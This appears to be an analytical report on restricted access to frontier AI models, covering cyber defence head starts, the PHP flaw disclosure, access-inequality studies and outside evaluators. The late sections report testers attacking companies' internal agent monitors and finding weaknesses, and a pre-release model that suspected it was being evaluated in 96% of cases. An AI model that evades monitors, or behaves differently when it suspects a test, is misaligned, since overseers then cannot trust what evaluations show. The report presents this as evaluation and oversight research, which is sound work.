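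The Next Web (2026) reports that in August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. The grants cover patching urgent flaws, automating repairs so that other projects can copy the method, and redesigning software to close off whole classes of attack. Redesigns could be especially valuable because each one might remove many flaws. But credits pay for computing, so they help only as far as models can take over work from maintainers, and someone still has to review each patch.

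None of this help requires restricting the model. Engineers can use the same process to check and repair flaws that a public model finds.

### How soon rivals and open models arrived

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. The first partners' head start has no single end date, because attackers may need different abilities and may or may not be able to get past a public service's filters.

| Model | Time after 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview |
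|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, public | About four weeks at most | Similar on AISI's short exercises, behind on its simulated attacks |
| Claude Fable 5, public | About two months | Stronger underlying model, with most cyber work blocked |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, limited preview | 11 weeks | Competitive at building exploits |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | 14 weeks | Far behind at building exploits |

GPT-5.5 quickly narrowed the gap on some kinds of work. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives June scores for CyberGym, which tests work with known flaws. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only verified defenders could use, scored 85.6%. On ExploitGym, which tests exploit building, GPT-5.5 scored 26.0% and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. Restricting access therefore protected little extra capability in working with known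 flaws, but a good deal in building exploits.

OpenAI previewed Sol on 26 June, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI says Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and OpenAI, its closest rival, took less than three. But access to Sol was also restricted at first, and the later public version had filters, so OpenAI catching up with Anthropic did not mean that attackers had caught up with defenders.

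Open-weight models matter more here, because attackers can run them without any filters. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 17 July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Kimi K3 did well against American models on at least one benchmark, but it was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. For that skill, the most dangerous one, the head start over attackers who relied on open weights had lasted more than three months and was not over.

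If open-weight models lag by eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, one would match Mythos Preview in early December 2026. The UK institute's more recent estimate for cyber abilities is four to seven months, which implies a match between August and early November. Both estimates are rough guides to a typical gap. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so open models may need longer than usual to match it.

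At about 23 patches a week, open-source maintainers would fix roughly 400 flaws in four months and 800 in eight. Anthropic expected its May scans to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. To fix those within eight months, maintainers would have to work about five times as fast, even if they ignored everything else. One more month of restriction would add about 100 patches at the current rate, while doubling the repair rate for eight months would add about 800.

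Each stronger restricted model creates a new head start, but maintainers begin it with earlier reports still to fix. By November, they had about 4,460 reported findings with no known patch. A model that writes patches they can trust is more useful to them than one that finds more flaws.

### Theft, imitation and leaked findings

These estimates assume that attackers wait for someone to publish an equally capable model. Attackers may instead steal the restricted model, take over an approved account, or train their own model to imitate its answers. Ee and Kraprayoon call the last method, known as adversarial distillation, "profoundly difficult to stop". A hostile government may also build a strong model of its own in secret.

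Defenders might not notice any of these, so they can't plan on having the full period. Suppose an open model will catch up in eight months, and attackers have a 5% chance, invented for illustration, of getting the restricted model in each month before then. The head start then has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of lasting all eight months, and it lasts about 6.7 months on average. Vendors should therefore fix the most dangerous flaws first, even if they expect to have time for all of them.

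Attackers can also learn about a flaw without having the model that found it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes it less useful to keep the details secret until a fix is ready. In open-source projects, the fix itself can be a clue, because developers often add it to the main public version of their code before it reaches the versions people use.

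Sometimes a fix never reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on flaws that developers have fixed in the main code but not in a released version. Searching for these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy, which helps both attackers and maintainers. Anthropic also cautions that the patches it counts may not be widely installed, so at most 629 known repairs have fully reached users.

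Some maintainers have decided that secrecy isn't worth the effort for smaller flaws. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports. This gives up any head start on those flaws but reduces the work per report. It makes sense if other people with AI tools would soon find the same flaws anyway.

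### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that had existed for decades. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaws to take over a web server without a password. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, ranked them among the most severe in software history, but said that exploiting them took an exceptionally complex series of steps.

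*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif discovered the flaws in August through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and that Wiz and others later verified them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* instead says that Calif found one critical flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz independently found both. OpenAI's version is probably right about Wiz, since OpenAI had no reason to give away credit due to its own programme. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also says that AI found the flaws before attackers did.

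At least one of the discoveries started from a known bug. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers using AI took two weeks to build working exploits from a bug that had stumped human developers for two years. An attacker could have started from the same bug. Much of the model's contribution was to show how dangerous a known problem was, and restricted models have had their clearest lead in this skill.

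Calif had privileged access through the programme, which, according to Krazit, opened OpenAI's "otherwise-gated" security models to open-source projects. But unlike Mythos Preview, Sol was not exclusive, because OpenAI also offered it to the public with filters. The public version completes hardly any advanced security requests, so anyone building an exploit with Sol would probably have needed looser safeguards. Calif's advantage therefore seems to have been help from the programme and fewer refusals.

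It is unclear whether Wiz used restricted access to find the flaws. Neowin lists the company among the first members of an OpenAI partner programme that offered GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, but Wiz may have used another model. If that model was open to anyone, restricted access was not necessary for the discovery. Either way, two teams found the same flaws within about two months, so the maintainers could not count on attackers missing them for long.

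The maintainers had up to two months to prepare fixes, with help from OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handle traffic for many websites, could prepare to protect sites before their owners installed the patch. This required telling more people about the flaws in advance, and any of them might accidentally reveal details.

The head start on these two flaws ended because word got out shortly before the fixes were ready, not because anyone had stolen a model or released an equal one. Krazit calls the process a model of cooperation that broke down "at the moment of truth". Some site owners went offline until they could patch, as Wikipedia did for certain services, and officials from the US to Japan told companies to install the fix or consider going offline.

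OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for handling such discoveries, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). This gives control to the people who have to write the fix, but they still have to choose between warning more defenders and keeping the flaw secret.

Publishing the fix let attackers study it while millions of sites were still unpatched. OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, argues in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that releasing fixes is only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media's UK edition had found no reports of mass exploitation. The preparation and the shutdowns may have prevented it, or attackers may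 have needed more than five days.

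## Studies of unequal access in business, education and science

In security, a vendor without the restricted model can still gain from the restriction if attackers lack the model too. A student or a chemist rarely has such an opponent. Some businesses gain when their rivals lack a tool, but only at the rivals' expense. For most people outside security, the loss from being left out is therefore the model effect, meaning the restricted model's advantage over public ones.

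Few studies measure the effect of restricting access to frontier models. Most of the careful studies compare people who have an AI tool with people who have none, and many of the tools were out of date by 2026. These studies can still show who benefits from a tool and whether people use it once they have it. They don't put a firm upper limit on what excluded users lose, because the restricted models of 2026 can do work that the older tools could not.

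Most of the studies below are randomised trials or natural experiments. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a ban changes access for some people but not for others.

### Stronger and weaker models at work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is the closest test of the model effect. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks from their own professions, each using one of 13 models or none. Experienced professionals graded the work, and good grades doubled participants' pay. Having an AI model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, and earnings per minute, including bonuses, from $0.73 to $1.79.

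The differences between models were much smaller. Each year of progress in the leading models cut task time by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. If open-weight models trail the best ones by six to twelve months, a person with the restricted model would finish about 4 to 8% sooner than a person with an open one. Newer models did not improve the quality of assisted work, although the models' unassisted work got better. Merali infers that people stop improving a piece of work once it seems good enough.

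This suggests a small loss for someone who uses a chatbot as an assistant, but it is weaker evidence about someone who lets a model work alone. The participants had an ordinary chat window with few tools, and AI gave no clear gain on tasks with many steps in other software. Models in late 2026 can do such tasks unattended. When nobody edits the output, a person's habits no longer limit its quality, and a stronger model could matter much more. Mozilla's search of Firefox was closer to this kind of work than to a consultant polishing a report.

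*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier trial of 300 professional translators across 1,800 tasks, did find that better models improved quality. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). Gains were four times as large for lower-skilled translators. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who gives a model only to the most expert organisations leaves out the people whose own work would improve most.

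A tool's design can matter as well as the strength of its model. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in summer business courses in which students who practised with simulated AI colleagues wrote better business plans than a control group with standard AI tools. Most of the researchers work at Google, which built the simulation, and they call the findings preliminary. Price may matter less than students fear. In *FairTutor* (2026), a cheap model's answers scored within half a point of a premium model's on 78% of students' questions, though the test did not measure what students learned from them.

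### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, randomly choosing which of them could use a business adviser built on GPT-4. According to the journal version, the adviser had no clear average effect on revenues or profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those doing well may have done over 15% better.

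The weaker entrepreneurs differed from the stronger ones in which advice they followed. The researchers found no sign that the two groups asked different questions or got different advice. If the groups were equal in size, the two effects would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which a trial this small could easily miss.

This makes it hard to estimate a model's value from the results of chosen partners. A developer that picks capable organisations will tend to see a result close to the 15%. That result is weak evidence about the organisations it left out, some of which would have gained nothing or done worse. Giving those organisations the model without helping them judge its advice could leave them worse off.

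By contrast, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people while they were using it, though the gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. The kind of work may explain why this result differs from the one in Kenya. AI can help a less educated person carry out a set task, but a shopkeeper has to decide which of several plausible suggestions suits the shop.

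### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Two teams used public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with programmers in neighbouring or similar countries, and reached opposite conclusions about beginners.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change much, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Beginners may have been losing time to wrong answers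 they could not recognise.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 developers over four months, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered developers' productivity by 6.4% and slowed their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6%. Beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT.

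The longer study is a better guide to the harm a lasting exclusion would do, because software takes weeks to write and a few days of data may capture little more than the disruption. Results from very short periods are also unstable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the first study, covered about 8,000 professional users and reported that output fell by around half for two days and then recovered. The larger study that replaced it found no such drop.

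The ban is more like restricted access to a frontier model than a trial with no AI is, because Italians lost a favourite tool but could still use rivals such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Some also got around the ban. If half the programmers had done so, a measured loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of about 12.8% for the rest, but Bonabi and colleagues think evasion was too limited to affect their estimates much.

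Evasion can be common when a restriction lasts longer. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used software trained to spot words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in scientific preprints. It estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries. High demand for help with English could explain some of the difference, but use was also higher in restricted Asian countries than in unrestricted Asian countries with similar expected demand.

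A restriction that people can evade so easily does little to hinder the users it excludes, including attackers. Vetting organisations one by one is probably harder to evade than blocking countries, so it would probably hinder honest outsiders more.

The least established scientists may lose the most if AI writing tools are restricted. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) finds the fastest growth in a group that often has to publish in a second language. But an older public model can polish an abstract, so these scientists need an adequate model much more than the strongest one.

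### Tutors that students barely used

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons, had privileged access to GPT-4 before its release and used it to launch a tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Three years later, Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor, for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly selected which year groups in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial mathematics sessions. Those students' scores rose slightly, by about as much as would be expected from the same practice exercises without AI. Although 96% of the students messaged the tutor at least once, the typical student did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made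 a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Younger pupils used AI even less in the trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026). Schools set aside time for an AI reading platform, but nearly half of the pupils without a human tutor to encourage them never opened it. Adding a tutor increased use by a few minutes a week at most.

Use was much higher in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around the tool. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used Google's Gemini for about half of their lessons over eight weeks. Pairs of students shared a device and worked on a problem, and the teacher then led a discussion. The estimated gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.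 Google was also testing its own product, though it hired an outside firm to set the tests.

Stronger students gained most, so equal access widened an existing gap, as it did in Kenya. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in a student's starting level in mathematics. A student who began one SD above average would therefore have gained about 0.45 SD, and one who began one SD below average only about 0.06 SD.

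Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned instructors at the University of Maryland to have a tutor based on GPT-4o on their course websites or to teach as usual. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor apparently lowered students' grades and greatly reduced their participation in online coursework. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

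But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the tutor harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 divided by 0.15) to produce the reported effect. That would move an average student almost to the bottom of the class, which a session or two with a chatbot is unlikely to do. The tutor might have changed how instructors taught everyone, or chance might have put a few of the harsher graders among the 30 instructors in the tutor group. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades, though the low usage is good evidence that students may ignore one.

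Two other university trials found that AI tools improved learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the tools for their own classes, and students took most of the tests on paper under supervision. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), students who could use an AI tutor throughout their study time did better than students who had to read on their own first.

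| Trial | Who took part | Effect on results | Use of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 secondary students | +0.26 SD | 69% reached the 12 hours requested |
| Tennessee | Remedial students in 18 schools | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | On a third of practice days for the typical student |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 students, 30 instructors | −0.37 SD in the same course; −0.29 SD overall | About 15% ever used it |
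| 19 universities | Classes with AI their instructors designed | +0.32 SD | Part of the course |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | +0.23 SD | During study for a test |

Maryland's overall figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard. None of these trials was designed to compare a stronger model with a weaker one. Google upgraded Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, but for every class at once, so nobody can tell whether the new version helped.

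Differences in how schools introduced the tools probably explain much of the variation in these results. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) also found the most encouraging signs when practice software made students work through their mistakes with the AI. A school without the newest model would probably do better to work on lesson design than to seek early access.

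### Genes and mice

Scientists have more experience with restricted inputs than with restricted models. Celera, a private company, claimed intellectual property over the human genes it sequenced first. It kept those rights for up to two years, until the public Human Genome Project sequenced the same genes again. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) estimates that the restriction reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%, compared with if they had always been public.

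Williams found the loss across a range of statistical tests, which makes it less likely that Celera's genes were simply less promising from the start. The loss also persisted after the restriction ended and anyone could use the genes. This suggests that a few months without access to an AI model may do more than delay a discovery.

In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper and easier for academics to get. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research using those mice with research using other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Research with the newly accessible mice increased, mostly because scientists explored more varied questions. The journal version adds that new researchers entered the field.

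This is better evidence for the value of unplanned uses than a list of inventive projects, because the comparison shows what happened without the extra openness. Scientists also did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, although a common defence of exclusive rights is that people will create less if they have to share.

Neither effect applies directly to AI models. A scientist without Mythos 5 can do much of the same work with a public model, whereas a scientist who studies one gene can't substitute another. The loss per project should therefore be smaller than 20 to 30% in most fields. But Celera's rights affected only work on particular genes, and a general model can help with almost any project, so a smaller loss could affect many more people.

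### AlphaFold 3 and its open copies

A closer parallel is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. The company described it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code. Scientists could use it on a free website, with a daily limit and a ban on commercial work. Many objected that they could not check the results properly or build on the method. The limits also left Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, in a strong position to use the system for drug discovery.

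Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released models similar to AlphaFold 3 within about four months of its release. In November 2024 DeepMind published the code and began giving academics the weights on request. Later that month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model that companies could also use. Outsiders had only DeepMind's website for a few months, much less than the two years that Celera's restrictions lasted.

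The dates show how fast competitors can end a restriction, but not how much research the delay prevented. AlphaFold 3 was also easier to rebuild than Mythos 5 would be, because DeepMind's paper explained how it worked. Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and a general model of that size costs far more to train. Scientists outside the list may therefore have to wait longer for an open equivalent, especially in a field where the public version is filtered.

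### Vetted access for biology

TechSpot reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave the model to "select biology researchers" and cyber defenders, and said a broader programme would follow. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has filters for biology and chemistry as well as security. Depending on the settings, Fable 5 refuses a flagged request or passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

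The biologist who got access to Fable 5 in June therefore benefited less than the accountant. Fable 5 could help with a budget or a grant application, but questions about biology could go to the older model. Anthropic's head of product management acknowledged that some harmless requests would go there too. The selected researchers' main privilege is avoiding these filters.

Neither TechSpot nor *Behold Mythos!* reports any measured benefit to the selected biologists. Two general scores suggest the benefit could be modest. Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the requests it declined, scored only four points higher than Opus 4.8 alone on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On Anthropic's later benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 scored within one percentage point of each other. But if the filtered and unfiltered versions score almost the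 same on a test, it probably contains few of the requests that the filters block.

A better test would give Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 legitimate requests that Fable 5 had declined. Biologists who did not know which model had answered could then judge whether each answer would have advanced their work. A developer could run this test without giving anyone new access to the model.

The risk is uncertain too. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 cannot replace human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons, but finds it "difficult to say" whether someone with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it to develop such weapons. Amodei's worry about pandemic viruses is a reason to be cautious even if the chance is small.

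It is a weaker reason to expect a head start to help. Nobody can patch human bodies or hospital ventilation in weeks, as a vendor can patch software. If a defence takes *D* months to build and attackers get an equal model after *T* months, people remain exposed for

*D* − *T* months, or not at all if *T* is longer than *D*.

Defenders with an eight-month head start can finish a three-month software repair before attackers catch up. If they need five years to roll out vaccines and better air filtration, the same head start only shortens the exposed period from 60 months to 52. Some biological defences are faster. For example, companies that make DNA to order can update the checks they run on customers and orders. A head start helps with these defences much as it does with software.

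Mozilla used Mythos Preview to remove flaws that an attacker might have exploited, but a biologist who uses Mythos 5 to study a cancer gene does not make a pandemic any less likely. Access for biologists mostly removes an obstacle that the filters create for legitimate research. That is a good reason to grant it widely to people who pass the checks, but not a reason to expect that the danger will have passed by the time the restriction ends.

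In biology, restricting access reduces risk mainly while it keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers. Developers who take the danger seriously will want to keep their filters for years, and excluded scientists will lose more with each stronger model. An open-weight model without filters could make the restriction pointless long before the slower defences are ready.

### How much excluded users lose

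For ordinary professional work with a chatbot, the best estimate of the loss from restricted access is a few per cent. Merali's 4 to 8% falls to an average of 2 to 4% if only half of the excluded people would have used the better model, and programmers lost about 6% under Italy's ban. Losses of this size add up across an economy, but they soon disappear if developers keep releasing new public models.

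The loss can be much larger for work that a model does mostly on its own, or for research that the public model's filters block. The 20 to 30% loss in the Celera case is a rough guide to what happens when scientists have no good substitute. The loss can be higher still, because a team that can't do a project without the restricted model loses the whole project.

How much someone loses from restricted access depends most on how close the available substitute is to the restricted model, followed by how long the restriction lasts and whether the person could have used the model well. The entrepreneurs who followed bad advice and the pupils who never opened their reading platform would have lost nothing by being left out. Skilled specialists in filtered fields have the most to lose, such as a virologist at a small university who could use Mythos 5 well but gets answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

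## Access for outside evaluators and safety researchers

Outside evaluators use their access to find out what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its developer controls it, whereas a virologist with Mythos 5 would use it to study viruses. Once evaluators publish their findings, a legislator or a rival developer can act on them without having access to the model. Evaluators also gain nothing when other people are denied access.

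Open access would give evaluators only part of what they need. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, anyone could test the model, but the weights would not show how closely Anthropic's staff watch it or how much faster they work with its help. Those facts are in company records, which companies usually show either to a few outsiders or to none. The marginal benefit of restricted access is then the difference between what people could reasonably conclude from public evidence and what they can conclude after reading the evaluator's report.

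### What each kind of access can show

| What the evaluator has | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | How the released product performs, filters included | Abilities behind the filters, and unreleased models |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the underlying model can do | How it arrives at its answers |
| The weights | How the model works inside, and what further training brings out | How the company uses and supervises it |
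| Company records | How well monitoring works and how fast progress is | Whatever the company did not record or did not show |

RUSI includes both the weights and development documents in white-box access. The table lists them separately because an evaluator can have either without the other.

Outside evaluators can do much useful work through a public service. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used public models to study how far AI can help with AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

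A low score on an evaluation may mean either that a model lacks an ability or that a filter blocked the request. In the online discussion of the essay *Model access for third-parties*, a METR researcher wrote that always having to work behind Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had given METR a version without safeguards. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research.

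### Cases in which access changed a conclusion

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and keeps fuller versions private. METR has reviewed several of the fuller versions, so it could compare them with the public ones.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found it inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that would have been hard to catch from the summary alone. Access exposed the flaws in the argument, but METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

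The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), went further. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, catastrophic risk was low from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The finding about monitoring matters more than the agreement on overall risk, because the models' abilities won't stay limited for long, and safety will depend more on monitoring as they improve.

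METR had much more access for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

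The internal benchmark scores changed the published numbers only a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, a figure from one of Anthropic's public model reports, to about 1.9. METR's 95% confidence interval for the newer figure, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the older one. Mowshowitz thinks the internal scores still matter because someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump rather than part of a lasting change of pace.

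METR's own change of mind is better evidence that access mattered. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the redacted material.

METR also found that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section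 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some findings would have been impossible without privileged access. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this. Nobody could have run these tests through a public service, because the monitoring systems operate only inside the companies.

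Government testers can learn about a model before its public release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such a test is poor evidence of how the model would behave when it did not suspect it was being tested. Outsiders could now look for the same tendency in Fable 5.2, the public version of the model, so AISI's access may mainly have made this finding available sooner. If the finding had depended on company records, outsiders might never have been able to reproduce it.

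### The argument for equal access

Many safety researchers want to use the best models in their work as well as study them. *Model access for third-parties*, which dates from around the end of June 2026, argues that they should have the same models as company staff. The proposal covers evaluators, academic laboratories, forecasters and groups working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, but not the general public. It has three main premises:

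1. AI will do a growing share of research, so people with better models will get more done.
2. Public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.
3. AI progress will accelerate, so the same lag will cost outsiders more and more.

The author projects that company staff's advantage in research productivity could grow from 2 times to 60 times. On those figures, giving outside organisations equal access might help them more than a tenfold increase in staff.

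The projection draws on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first three columns of figures show how many times faster software research goes with each AI model. The last column shows the newest model's figure divided by those for the older models.

| Projected date | Newest model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older | Staff's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
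| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 |

To see what an advantage of 60 requires, suppose the speed-up from the newest model doubles every *d* months. An outsider whose model is *L* months behind then faces a disadvantage of

2^(*L*/*d*).

A lag of three to six months would create a twofold disadvantage only if the speed-up from AI doubled every three to six months, and a 60-fold disadvantage only if it doubled every two weeks to a month. METR's November estimate supports the idea that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is far from enough to show growth that fast.

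The advantage also shrinks if AI can't speed up every part of the work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this problem for coding. If half of a project's time goes on other tasks that AI doesn't speed up, even instant coding can at most double the output. More generally, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *u*, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*u*).

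If AI could speed up 90% of a safety researcher's work, the May 2029 figures imply that someone with the newest model would work 9.9 times as fast as without AI, and someone with a model six months older 5.0 times as fast. The newer model's advantage would be about twofold, rather than 189-fold. An AI that could do all of the work would remove the limit set by the other 10%, and the projection assumes models close to that by 2029. But the author accepts that the table probably overstates the gap, since outsiders will often work in fields where AI helps less than in software.

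A twofold advantage is therefore plausible, while a 60-fold advantage depends on a very fast acceleration and on AI taking over nearly all of the work. Even a twofold advantage matters, because if equal access doubled outside researchers' output, it would do about as much as doubling their number.

The author was probably wrong to predict that safeguards would contribute little to the gap. Researchers replied that safeguards already mattered. One said that cybersecurity filters had been a huge issue for work on controlling AI systems. Another, at Forethought, said that Fable had blocked their work "reasonably often" during about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through strategy. Participants knew of vetted programmes for cybersecurity but of none that loosened the filters on AI research. A programme that loosened those filters would help outside researchers even without access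 to the models that companies keep for their own staff.

Even with the same model, outsiders would still be at a disadvantage to developers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough claim that companies run their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The essay's author thinks philanthropists could pay for billions of dollars' worth of use if developers sold it without a markup. Researchers who study models may also need to retrain them or inspect their internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window.

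### Dependence on the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Financial auditors have to meet much stricter rules.

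The November assessment supports the complaint about authority. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could disclose this but could not insist on the check. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

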